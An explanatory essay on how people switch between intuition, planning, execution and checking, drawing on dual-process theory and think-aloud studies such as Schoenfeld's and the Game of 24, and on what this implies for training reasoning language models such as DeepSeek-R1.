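# How People Switch Between Ways of Reasoning, and What It Implies for the Design of Language Models

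## What is a mode of reasoning, and what counts as switching?

A mode of reasoning is a recognisable way of working on a problem, such as planning, carrying out steps, checking a result or trusting the first answer that comes to mind. Switching means choosing a mode at the start of a problem or moving from one mode to another while working on it. People seldom stay in one mode throughout a hard problem. A student trying to prove a geometry theorem may guess, draw a figure, calculate for ten minutes, notice that the result is absurd and start again from a different idea. Psychologists have studied switching for half a century, under several names. More recently, it has become a practical concern for engineers who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these programs can now either answer at once or write out pages of working first.

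### One puzzle, several modes

In the Game of 24, a player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13, such as 4, 7, 8 and 8. The player must use each number exactly once to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

A player who knows her times tables sees the 4, and 6 × 4 comes to mind. She could not report any steps that led to it. This is associative judgement, in which an answer, or part of one, arrives quickly and without deliberate work. Psychologists also call it intuition, Type 1 or System 1. There is no 6 among the numbers, so she decides to keep the 4 for last and make 6 from 7, 8 and 8. This is planning, which means deciding what to do, and in what order, before doing it. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found from recordings of several hundred people that players seldom work backwards from the target like this, although it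 seems to help.

Execution is carrying out the chosen plan. Here she computes 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. She then checks that (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 uses each of the four numbers once. Revision covers this kind of checking and any change to the result or the plan that follows from it. Nothing needs to change in this case, but a player in a hurry could announce 8 × 4 − 8, which also makes 24, before noticing that it leaves out the 7.

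The puzzle can be solved without any insight by trying every possibility. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) puts the size of the search at 1,536, because four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders and each of the three gaps between them can take any of four operators (24 × 64). That count leaves out brackets, which the solution above needs (without them, 7 − 8 ÷ 8 × 4 comes to 3). Four numbers in a row can be bracketed in five ways, so the full list has 7,680 entries, or half that when two of the numbers are the same. Few people would attempt to go through such a list, though a computer can do it in an instant. Doing so is a formal procedure, a fixed sequence of rule-governed steps.

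The formal procedures that people do run are shorter, and they learned most of them at school. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the example of 17 × 24 in *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Most adults can tell immediately that 123 and 12,609 are wrong. To get the correct answer, 408, they have to retrieve what Kahneman calls "the cognitive program for multiplication" and run it, holding intermediate results in mind. Their pupils widen while they work and narrow again when they finish or give up.

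So one stretch of work can have several of these labels. Doing long multiplication in the head is execution, because the person is carrying out something already decided. It is also a formal procedure, because a rule dictates each step, and it is deliberation, because it is slow, effortful and draws on working memory (the small store that holds information while a person uses it). Much of the confusion about switching comes from mixing labels for what a piece of work does for the solution, such as "execution", with labels for the mental process behind it, such as "deliberation".

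### Three senses of switching

The player with 4, 7, 8 and 8 could have accepted her first impression without deliberating. Writers who speak of switching sometimes mean this decision about whether to deliberate at all. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) says a theory of it has to explain how a reasoner knows that she can rely on the answer that came to mind and, once she has begun to deliberate, when she goes back to relying on intuition. Experimenters study this by trying to prevent deliberation. They impose a short deadline, or make people memorise something while they answer, and compare the answers with those of people who had time and nothing to memorise. If the answers differ, deliberation probably contributed something. Because the method compares groups, it reveals very little about the order of the steps in any one person's reasoning.

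Moving between the phases of one problem is different from starting to deliberate. Our player was already deliberating when she moved from planning to execution and then to checking, so a theory of when people start to deliberate doesn't explain those moves. The evidence for them comes mainly from think-aloud protocols, which are records of what people say while they solve a problem. Researchers divide the transcript into episodes, each with a single function such as reading, exploring or verifying, and look at where one episode ends and the next begins. Ten minutes of one person's speech can contain many switches. But the record is incomplete, because people may make a quick association without saying it aloud.

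People also hand subproblems to procedures. Someone who meets 17 × 24 halfway through a longer calculation stops choosing her own steps for a while, follows the rule she learned, and takes the product back to the main problem. Researchers can mainly measure how well people apply such a rule once they are using it, and these measurements don't show what made them use it. Evans's *Deductive Reasoning* reports results for two equally valid rules of logic. Given "if the letter is B, then the number is 3" and told that the letter is B, nearly everyone concludes that the number is 3. When told instead that the number is not 3, only about 60% accept that the letter is not B.

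Because the methods differ so much, a finding about one of these events does not automatically apply to the others. For example, evidence that people reason worse against a deadline does not show that they would reason better by alternating more often between planning and checking. Engineers who cite "human switching" to support a design should therefore say which kind they mean.

### Dual-process theory

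The best-known psychological theory in this area concerns the decision to deliberate. It goes back to a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The visible faces include A, 3 and 7. The right choice is A and 7, since only an A paired with something other than 3 can break the rule, but most people choose A alone or A and 3. Wason first supposed that they were trying to prove the rule true. Evans showed that they were instead picking the cards the rule mentioned. When the rule contains a negative ("if there is a G, there is not a 4"), most people choose G and 4, which happens to be correct.

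In a 1975 study by Wason and Evans, participants gave sensible explanations for their choices. Those with the ordinary rule wrote that they were trying to confirm it, and those with the negative rule wrote that they were trying to refute it. Wason and Evans proposed that an unconscious process had selected the cards in both cases and that conscious reasoning had only justified the choice afterwards. This is also a reason for caution about verbal evidence, though think-aloud protocols ask people to report their thoughts as they occur, which is less demanding than explaining them. Later work gave conscious reasoning a larger role. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues found that 71% of participants accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, while 10% accepted one of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion. People also accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, so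 both logic and belief affected their answers.

Such results led to the idea of two types of process, which Kahneman's book made famous as System 1 (automatic, quick, almost effortless) and System 2 (attentive and laborious). He writes about them as two characters, but says that this is shorthand for a description and explains nothing by itself. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines the two types more strictly. Type 2 processing requires working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, while Type 1 processing is autonomous and does not need working memory. The types often also differ in speed, consciousness and correctness, but these differences do not define them. In this account, a Type 1 process produces a default answer, which Type 2 reasoning may then change. Critics dispute much of this, including whether the two types differ in kind.

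Evans and Stanovich also use "mode" more narrowly than we do above. For them, modes are styles within Type 2 thinking that vary by degree from one person to another, and they warn against confusing modes with the two types. Planning and revision are not "types" in their sense either, since both can involve deliberation from start to finish.

### Tokens, traces and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each new token takes roughly one more pass through the network, so a model that writes more before its answer also does more computation before it.

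This is one reason why it helps to have a model write out intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. At first, users got these steps by adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to the question. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before answering, so users don't need to ask for one. For the puzzle above, a trace might contain the attempt 8 × 4 − 8, then a remark that the 7 is missing, then a search through factors of 24. All three kinds of switching have a counterpart here. The model may answer directly or write a trace, it may move from planning to checking within the trace, and it may send a calculation to a calculator or a piece of code. However, a trace is only text, so the words "let me check" in it do not establish that the model checked anything.

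Developers can train a model to write traces by giving it human examples to imitate or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and rules checked whether the final result was right and whether the working was in its proper place. The training algorithm then scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes answers like the correct ones more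 probable and answers like the wrong ones less probable. The calculation doesn't take into account how the working proceeds, so a correct answer reached by a careful plan gets the same score as one reached after forty false starts.

DeepSeek first applied this to a model that had seen no worked solutions in this stage of its training, and called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without anyone asking for these changes, the traces grew longer during training and came to include verification, reflection and attempts at alternative approaches, with a sudden rise at one point in the use of the word "wait".

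### Should a model switch as people do?

DeepSeek left out the human examples because it hypothesized that patterns of reasoning defined by people might limit what a model could discover. The results of R1-Zero fit the hypothesis but don't settle it, because the underlying model had already trained on a huge amount of human writing, some of which must show people checking their work. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek put back several thousand examples written in a conversational, human style and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. This is limited evidence that human-like working can reduce performance, since the result reflects the effect of consistent language, and the effect of human-like switching could be quite different.

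The opposite case starts from the way people already manage long problems. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes human problem solving as an alternation between extended reasoning, abstraction and reflection, and builds a model that similarly pauses to summarise its working and continues from the summary. This argument for copying people is weaker than it looks, because the resemblance is an analogy and the same discussion also appeals to human learning by trial and error to justify reinforcement learning.

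Engineers can build the switch and let training determine how the model uses it. In *Switch-Reasoner* (2026), a system for questions that may include images, the model first decides whether to call a "thinking tool", then writes its output. This splits the probability of an output in a given mode into the probability of choosing that mode and the probability of the output once the mode is fixed: π(o, m | q) = π(m | q) × π(o | q, m), where q is the question, m the mode and o the output. Because choosing a mode is a separate, visible action, a reward can make that choice more or less likely. *HRBench* (2026) describes other ways to choose the mode. The prompt can leave the choice to the model, a separate router can choose before the model begins, or the model can start in one mode and switch when a signal in its partial working triggers the change.

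A model without such help may choose badly. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studies models that can either reason in a straight line or backtrack. On arithmetic with counterfactual rules, they mostly reasoned in a straight line. Forcing them to backtrack, for instance by starting the trace with "Okay", raised performance by up to 60%. On other tasks, they reasoned at length when shorter reasoning would have been enough. However, these models learned the two styles from the outputs of two different DeepSeek models, so the result is only loosely relevant to a model that developed its own habits through reinforcement learning.

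*Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) finds that work on adaptive reasoning has mainly dealt with turning thinking on or off, and has not yet addressed richer choices such as whether to reason forwards from what is given or backwards from the goal. The player who started from 6 × 4 made one of these richer choices, and turning thinking on or off would not have helped her make it.

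## What do recordings of people thinking aloud show about planning, execution and revision?

Two players of the Game of 24 can reach the same solution even if one works backwards from 6 × 4 and the other tries combinations until one makes 24. To tell these approaches apart, a researcher has to know what each player was considering, and the oldest method is to have them talk while they work. Recordings of people doing this suggest that they plan less than one might expect and make many of their plans after they have started. In hard mathematics, success also depends a good deal on whether they notice that an approach is failing and abandon it.

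### Turning speech into data

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, based much of their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* on think-aloud recordings. They described problem solving as a search in which the solver has a current state, a goal and operations that turn one state into another. The solver's words show which states she visits. Newell and Simon also drew on think-aloud data for their General Problem Solver, an early program that compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation to reduce the difference. The samples were tiny, sometimes just one person, because coding a transcript by hand took so long.

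In *Protocol Analysis*, K. Anders Ericsson and Simon later set out when such reports can be trusted. They argued that people can report thoughts they are already attending to without changing what they think next. Putting a thought that is not yet in words, such as a mental picture, into words takes time but should not change the thought that follows. Asking people to explain their thinking is riskier, because explaining requires them to think about things they otherwise would not have.

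The person who codes the transcript can record every operation or divide the transcript into episodes, as Alan Schoenfeld did. Schoenfeld, a mathematician who turned to studying how students solve problems, used six labels: *read*, *analyse*, *explore*, *plan*, *implement* and *verify*. In *analyse* the solver tries to understand the problem and stays close to what it states, while in *explore* she looks more loosely for anything that might help. *Plan* and *implement* correspond to planning and execution, and *verify* is the checking part of revision. Later users of the scheme, including researchers who apply it to language models, add a seventh label, *monitor*, for remarks about how the work is going.

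Schoenfeld's lecture slides, *Learning to Think Mathematically (or like a scientist, or a writer)*, include all 56 lines that a mathematics professor spoke while working on a two-part problem. He first had to show how to use a ruler and compass to draw a line parallel to a triangle's base that cuts the triangle's area in half. He then had to say whether similar lines could cut the triangle into five equal parts. The labels in the table are one plausible way to code what he said. A and B stand for the height and base of the whole triangle, and a and b for those of the small triangle above the line.

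| Lines | What the professor does | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the problem aloud | Read |
| 2–8 | Admits that he does not know where to start, sketches a line, sees that the two triangles are similar and works out that ab must equal ½AB | Analyse |
| 9–20 | Decides to mark off a = A/√2 on the height and recalls how to construct that length | Plan, then implement |
| 21 | Multiplies the new height and base to confirm that the area is half | Verify |
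| 22–40 | Turns to five parts, considers repeated halving, finds that he can cut off 1/5, 2/5 and 4/5, and is left with 3/5 | Analyse and explore |
| 41–56 | Sees that 3/5 requires a length of √15, gets stuck, and finally constructs it | Explore, then implement |

Even in this clear case, the coder has to make decisions. In line 9 the professor says that he can construct √2 and will then be able to draw the line, which is a plan, but he starts the construction almost immediately. Another coder could put the boundary between planning and execution two lines later. The remark about not knowing where to start is a single sentence inside a longer analysis, and a scheme with only six labels would not capture it. Schoenfeld recorded such remarks by drawing a small triangle on his charts wherever the solver commented on the state of the solution.

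### Students who do not turn back

These charts have elapsed time along the bottom and the six activities down the side, so readers can quickly see how long the solver spent on each. Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) compares the professor's chart with that of two students who worked together on an unfamiliar problem. The students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for their full 20 minutes, despite clear evidence that they were getting nowhere. When Schoenfeld asked how the approach would have helped them, they couldn't say.

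Schoenfeld's slides give an example of such an attempt. The task was to choose three points on a circle so that the triangle between them has the largest possible area, and to justify the choice. Two students guessed, correctly, that the triangle should be equilateral. They then spent 20 minutes computing its area without asking what the calculation was for. Even if they calculated correctly, the result would have been of little use, because the area of one triangle does not show that all the others are smaller.

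The professor's chart, by contrast, shows that he spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem and often commented on his progress. He also had plenty of bad ideas, but according to *Learning to think mathematically*, he differed from the students in dropping those that led nowhere. He solved the problem, while the vast majority of students did not. The comparison is a little unfair, since the students' chart records two people talking to each other under a time limit and the professor was talking to himself. But the students' behaviour was common. In Schoenfeld's more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems, the students quickly settled on a direction and kept to it regardless in roughly 60% of the attempts.

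Ordinary schoolwork gives students little practice in reconsidering their approach. In a unit test on quadratic equations, everyone knows they will need the quadratic formula. Schoenfeld asked students in twelve high school mathematics classes how long a typical homework problem should take someone who understands the material, and the average answer was 2.2 minutes. A student who expects to finish in two minutes has no reason to stop after five and reconsider the method. Students also fail to look for an easy method before they try a hard one. When a group of students was asked for the integral of x/(x² − 9), half substituted u = x² − 9, which gives ½ ln|x² − 9| almost at once. A quarter used partial fractions, and an eighth used a trigonometric substitution. All three methods work, but the second and third take far more effort.

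In his college course, Schoenfeld tried to change these habits. For about a third of class time, students worked in groups of three or four while he walked around and asked what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help them. At first they had no answers. Because he kept asking, they began to prepare answers in advance, and by the end of the term they were asking themselves the same questions. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts were of the choose-and-persist kind, and students solved more problems.

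After the course, one pair of students began with an approach that rested on an unfounded assumption, noticed this within a few minutes and chose another. That one was also bad, and it led them into eight and a half minutes of complicated computation. Then one of them said that they weren't getting anywhere and proposed starting again, and they soon found a solution. The course had made them quicker to abandon a plan, but their first choices were still as poor as those of untrained students. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the higher success rate, because the course also taught problem-solving strategies, which could have raised it on their own.

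### Does regulation or knowledge make the expert?

The professor's case seems to show the value of regulation, the habit of watching one's own progress and acting on what one sees, because he started with fewer of the necessary facts and procedures at hand than most of the students. But he got through the second part partly because he knew a lot of mathematics. He recognised that the answer depended on whether √15 is constructible, a question from an algebra course he remembered teaching five years before. A student who regulated her work perfectly but had never met the idea might have given up.

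Thomas DeFranco compared people who all had the mathematical knowledge they needed. Selden and Selden (1997), in *What Does It Take to Be an Expert Problem Solver?*, report that his pilot study of eight mathematicians with doctorates disappointed him because many neither solved the problems nor showed the self-monitoring that Schoenfeld had led him to expect. At Schoenfeld's suggestion, he repeated the study with two groups of eight men. The men in the first group were nationally or internationally known and had together published 836 articles. The second group were working mathematicians with 132 articles between them and no comparable honours. Each man worked on four problems with no time limit while a tape recorder ran. The eminent mathematicians succeeded in 29 of their 32 attempts, and the others in 7 of 32.

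One of the problems asks for a proof that if a side of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two, the opposite angle is smaller than the average of the other two angles. Since the angles add up to 180°, this amounts to proving that the angle α opposite side a is below 60°. The law of cosines gives cos α = (b² + c² − a²)/2bc. Because a is less than (b + c)/2, cos α must be greater than (3b² + 3c² − 2bc)/8bc, which is at least ½ because b² + c² is never less than 2bc. So α is below 60°. A good school pupil could manage this proof, but someone who has forgotten the law of cosines has to find a different one. Men in both groups had forgotten such facts, but as Selden and Selden describe it, the gaps held back only the second group.

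DeFranco concluded that both groups were experts in mathematics but only the first, the eminent mathematicians, were experts at solving problems. His coding of control decisions (what to try, when to stop, when to change) supports this in part. The eminent mathematicians made decisions that helped them in 22 attempts. In 17 attempts, the others avoided wild goose chases but made poor use of what they knew. This suggests that expertise takes more than turning back in time, since the second group avoided hopeless directions or turned back from them and still failed at most of the problems. Helpful decisions also don't fully account for the first group's success. The eminent mathematicians solved 29 problems but made helpful decisions in only 22 attempts, so at least seven of their solutions came without such decisions.

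DeFranco also did not match the groups on knowledge. Someone who has published a hundred papers has probably seen more problems and knows more ways around a missing fact, and a coder listening to the tape could easily mistake that knowledge for good regulation. Regulation and knowledge also seem to grow together. Lester, Garofalo and Kroll taught self-monitoring to two seventh-grade classes for 16 hours over 12 weeks, and *Learning to think mathematically* reports their conclusion that regulation develops alongside understanding of the concepts and is best taught within a particular subject. The safest reading is that regulation gives people the chance to use what they know but cannot supply alternatives they don't know.

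### Plans made on the way

Some planning comes before execution, though Schoenfeld's list of episodes, which runs from reading to verifying, isn't necessarily the proper order of work. Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave children pieces of cardboard railway track to make into a closed loop. Four- and five-year-olds picked up pieces more or less at random and laid them down in that order. Eight- and nine-year-olds first sorted the pieces into straight and curved, then took them from the piles in a regular pattern. The planning was visible in the children's actions, so the finding doesn't depend on what they could put into words.

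Adults with a more complicated task are less orderly. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth gave people a map of an imaginary town and a list of more errands than would fit into one day, some urgent (getting medicine from the druggist) and some not (ordering a book). People sometimes ranked the errands, picked the top few and then worked out a route. Often, though, they reconsidered which errands to do because of a detail of the route, or jumped ahead to the afternoon to deal with a difficulty that a decision about the morning had exposed. The Hayes-Roths called such planning "largely opportunistic". It includes revision, since people change parts of the plan before carrying out any of it.

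Writing is perhaps the clearest case of modes interrupting one another. Linda Flower and John Hayes asked writers to think aloud while composing, and drew on the recordings in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981). They divided writing into three processes. Planning covers finding ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating turns the ideas into sentences, and reviewing means evaluating and changing what is there. A writer can use any of these processes at any time, whereas teachers then commonly described writing as a series of stages in which one prepares, drafts and rewrites. She may stop mid-sentence because she sees that the sentence is wrong, find that the problem is in the argument, replan the paragraph and then finish a different sentence. In their model, a "monitor" controls when a writer moves from one process to another, and they thought that this varied with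 the writer's habits. Some people start drafting almost immediately and others wait until they have a full plan.

The observations about goals matter more for the study of switching than the list of processes does. Writers set new goals because of what they had just written, and sometimes replaced the goal they had started with. If that is right, a coder who marks a return to planning as a failure of the first plan will often be mistaken, since the writer may have learned something by drafting. The monitor, by contrast, is little more than a name for the fact that writers move between processes, and it does not predict when a given writer will do so.

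### 4,947 attempts at one kind of puzzle

All these studies used small samples or selected examples. Wurgaft and colleagues used software to avoid the labour of coding by hand. They recruited 640 people online to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, giving each person ten problems and up to three minutes per problem. A speech recognition program transcribed the recordings. After removing faulty recordings, recordings with no relevant content and one repeated problem, they had 4,947 attempts by 541 people. They believe this is the largest think-aloud experiment so far.

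A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a search graph in the style of Newell and Simon. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers the player still has, and each arrow is an operation. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, computing 8 ÷ 8 leads to the set 4, 7, 1, then 7 − 1 leads to 4, 6, and 6 × 4 leads to 24. If the player says she needs a 6 to go with the 4, the model adds an arrow backwards from 24 to the pair 4, 6. This arrow marks a subgoal, which is the closest thing in the coding to an explicit plan.

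Subgoals were rare. Only 445 attempts (9.0%) contained one, and 58% of the participants never set any. Most subgoals were pairs of factors, such as 6 and 4. This makes sense because only four pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24, while many more add up to it.

The finding is hard to square with the idea that people habitually plan. But it concerns one form of planning, working backwards from the goal, and only when the player put it into words. Someone who silently looks two steps ahead before saying "8 divided by 8" leaves the same graph as someone who tries the division on a whim. A remark that there must be some multiplication in the solution is arguably a plan, yet the coding has no place for it. The puzzle also gives people little reason to plan, because a solution has just three operations and a wrong try costs a few seconds. Nor did people search blindly. They clustered around the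 same sequences of two or three operations far more than a program that made random legal moves did, so they shared some strategies that went beyond a single step. (Models of how far ahead people look come up later, with the choice between strategies.)

People solved 65% of the problems on which they set one subgoal and 53% of those on which they set none. They solved 47% when they set more than one, which is not reliably different from 53%. The higher success rate with one subgoal may not mean that planning helps, because some sets of numbers make a subgoal easy to spot and may be easier to solve anyway. The pattern also became weaker or lost statistical significance when Wurgaft and colleagues used two other language models, which made more errors, to do the coding.

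Twenty-nine of the problems could only be solved with division, and people solved 20% of these, against 59% of the rest. Of those who failed, 47% never tried dividing. They were still trying other things, since people generally tried more operations on the problems they failed than on those they solved (partly, no doubt, because an attempt ended as soon as the answer was right). Schoenfeld's students stayed with one approach for 20 minutes, while these players dropped one combination after another but used only familiar operations. The two groups would differ greatly in a count of switches, but both went wrong by not asking what else they could do.

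### Revision when the rules are unknown

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Unlike players of the Game of 24, who know the rules from the start, these players had to find out what the controls did and what counted as winning. The data set has 144 completed games by 64 people, with about 137,000 actions matched to what the players were saying.

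Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the purpose of each stretch of play. It judged that 47.2% of actions pursued a goal, 9.1% served only to gather information and 28.4% did both. One player, for example, tried to connect two shapes while remarking that she would see what happened. Labels such as "explore" and "implement" therefore overlap for more than a quarter of the actions. When people sought information, they were testing a specific hypothesis 49.2% of the time. Another 40.6% of the time, they had no hypothesis and just wanted to know what something did.

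Revision was very frequent. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 attempts that failed to reach an intended goal, and players recovered from 916 of them. One player planned to put an orange object in position and then move a yellow one. Moving the yellow one also shifted the orange one, so she had to work out how the two were connected and plan again. Players also corrected 134 of 136 slips in which they had pressed or clicked something other than what they intended. Correcting a slip means redoing the action without changing the plan, which is a reason to count these corrections separately from changes of plan.

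The 91% recovery rate comes from a data set that contains only games players finished, so anyone who got stuck for good is missing. This selection must explain much of the apparent conflict with Schoenfeld's finding that 60% of attempts had no change of direction. The setting probably matters too. When a plan fails in a game, the screen shows it within seconds. Two students computing the area of a triangle get no such signal and have to check their own progress by asking what the area is for. If so, people revise readily when they get feedback that they are wrong, and Schoenfeld's course taught students to manage without that feedback.

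### How far can the recordings be trusted?

Talking might change the thinking it is meant to reveal. Wurgaft and colleagues had another 60 people play in silence. They solved 53% of their problems, while people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067), but with only 60 silent players, a real loss of a few percentage points could easily go undetected. Talking did slow people down, to 125 seconds per problem compared with 118 in silence.

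Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down without changing their thoughts. To test whether the thoughts stayed the same, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether the same problems were hard for silent and talking players. The two groups' success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79. Two random halves of the talking players correlated at 0.83, so the silent players differed from the talkers hardly more than the talkers differed among themselves. A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best had also found no evidence that the instruction to think aloud changes behaviour. These results suggest that talking has little effect on which problems people solve. They are weaker evidence about the order in which people plan, calculate and check, since talking could make everyone check a little more often without changing which problems are hard.

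The wording of the instructions may also matter. Liu and colleagues told their players that they cared mainly about how detailed the spoken explanation was, not about speed. Ericsson and Simon would have objected to the word "explanation". Players who feel they must explain each move to a listener may reflect more than they would alone, which could account for some of the testing and replanning in the data.

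Coding also introduces errors. For the Game of 24, two of the researchers coded the same 50 attempts by hand, and the team measured agreement by counting the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into the other's. The two coders did not agree perfectly, and all seven language models the team tested agreed with them less than the coders agreed with each other. Even so, the graphs usually had the path to the solution right. The savings seem to justify using a model, since hand-coding every attempt would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude took less than two and cost $74. For ARC-AGI-3, one author reviewed 30 of the stretches that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified by purpose and agreed with all of them, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

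Coders can't recover thoughts that people never said aloud. In the Game of 24, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, although the program told people to speak up whenever they went quiet. People who fall silent may well be thinking hardest, or the answer may simply have come to them. ARC-AGI-3 players sometimes expressed an insight only as an exclamation, so the coding model had to guess the insight from what the player did next.

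Schoenfeld's professor talked almost without a break, but his transcript has the same kind of gap at its most important point. In line 43 he notices that √15 is √(16 − 1) but rejects the idea because it "doesn't seem the way to go". Over the next lines he tries to remember his algebra, mentions vaguely remembering something called a quadratic extension, swears, and says "Wait a minute!" twice. In line 55 he returns to the rejected idea and draws a right triangle with one side of length 1 and a hypotenuse of √16, so the third side is √15. He says nothing that connects the quadratic extension with the triangle.

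## What makes a person move from a first impression to deliberation?

To find out what makes people doubt a quick judgement, psychologists use problems that are much smaller than Schoenfeld's and that give most people the same first impression. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People are asked what the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

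Anyone who can add can check the answer of 10 cents in a few seconds, but it is hard to explain why they would. Until they check, it looks like any other easy answer, and most easy answers are fine. They seem to need the result of deliberation before they can know that this answer requires it.

Sometimes new information from outside prompts a person to deliberate. De Neys gives the example of someone who expects a new colleague called Sue to be a woman and then hears that Sue is a man. The surprise is enough to make that person start thinking. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, a 2024 study, reports that people averaged 2.7 correct answers on eight problems of the bat-and-ball type, and 3.9 once they learned which of their answers were wrong and could try again. So some of the errors came from a failure to notice the mistake, but people corrected fewer than a quarter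 of their wrong answers even when they knew which ones were wrong.

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick found something similar in 59 studies with 72,310 people, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), people often keep the wrong intuitive answer despite whatever reflection the experimenters can induce, and many stand by it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicts it. An account of the trigger can therefore explain when people start to deliberate, but not, by itself, whether they reach the right answer.

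### Five accounts that De Neys rejects

In the standard version of dual-process theory, System 2 switches on when it detects a conflict between System 1's default answer and its own more careful reasoning. De Neys objects that this is circular, because System 2 can detect the conflict only if it is already running and has worked out the careful answer.

A common fix is to suppose that System 2 always runs at low effort and switches to full effort when it detects a problem. De Neys objects that if low effort is enough to produce the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents, then even people with very little working memory should find it. If it isn't enough, System 2 has nothing to compare 10 cents with. The second half of this objection is a little too strong, because people can often find out that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A player of the Game of 24 can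 notice that 8 × 4 − 8 leaves out the 7 and still not know the solution. But most people do answer 10 cents, which they wouldn't do if they made a quick check of this kind every time.

Other theorists propose a third system that automatically compares the outputs of System 1 and System 2. This doesn't explain what starts deliberation, because the third system can't make the comparison until System 2 has produced an output.

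In parallel models, both systems start work on every problem, so nothing has to switch deliberation on. De Neys considers this wasteful, because nobody needs to deliberate to work out half of $100. It also makes quick answers hard to explain. People can't answer quickly if the fast system waits for the slow one, and if it doesn't wait, their answers go unchecked. A defender of these models could let the slow system switch off when it isn't needed, but would then have to explain how a person knows that it isn't needed.

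The last account is that people have no internal switch. They go with their first impression unless no answer comes to mind or somebody tells them to deliberate. De Neys concedes that this is coherent. It explains why people say 10 cents, but not why some say 5 cents without any prompting.

He traces all these troubles to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to such a problem. Without that assumption, a switch is easy to describe. Both 10 cents and 5 cents can come to mind intuitively, and the clash between them starts deliberation. People can notice the clash without deliberating. But the proposal depends on evidence that people do have correct intuitions about problems that are supposed to require deliberation.

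### What people answer before they can deliberate

Much of that evidence comes from the two-response experiment, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. Participants see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, then see it again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) added measures to keep deliberation out of the first answer.

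Participants solved two kinds of problem. In the first, they read that a person chosen at random from a study of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers was "strong", and judged which of the two the person was more likely to be. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the base rates make an engineer far more likely. In the second, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. A believable conclusion could mislead them, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Each participant also got control problems in which the tempting answer was correct, such as one with 995 boxers and 5 engineers.

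The four experiments had 419 participants in total. The first group received only an instruction to answer quickly. The second had three seconds, about as long as other people had needed only to read the problem and click. The third gave the first answer while remembering a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which occupies working memory. The fourth had both the deadline and the memory task. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred on the problems with a tempting wrong answer, averaged over the four experiments.

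| First answer | Final answer | Base rates | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common outcome was a wrong first answer that the person never corrected, as the standard theory predicts. But when the final answer was right, the first answer had usually been right too, in 74.8% of cases for base-rate problems and 87.6% for syllogisms. People rarely corrected a wrong first answer, although doing so is supposed to be the main function of System 2.

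Each problem had only two options, so guessing would have produced some correct first answers, but it can't explain all of them. Someone who followed the stereotype on some trials and guessed at random on the rest would gain as much accuracy on the misleading problems as she lost on the control problems, so her two percentages would add up to 100. The actual percentages of correct first answers on misleading and control problems add up to about 126 for base rates (33% plus 93%) and 123 for syllogisms (46% plus 77%). People must have been responding to something besides the stereotype or the believability of the conclusion.

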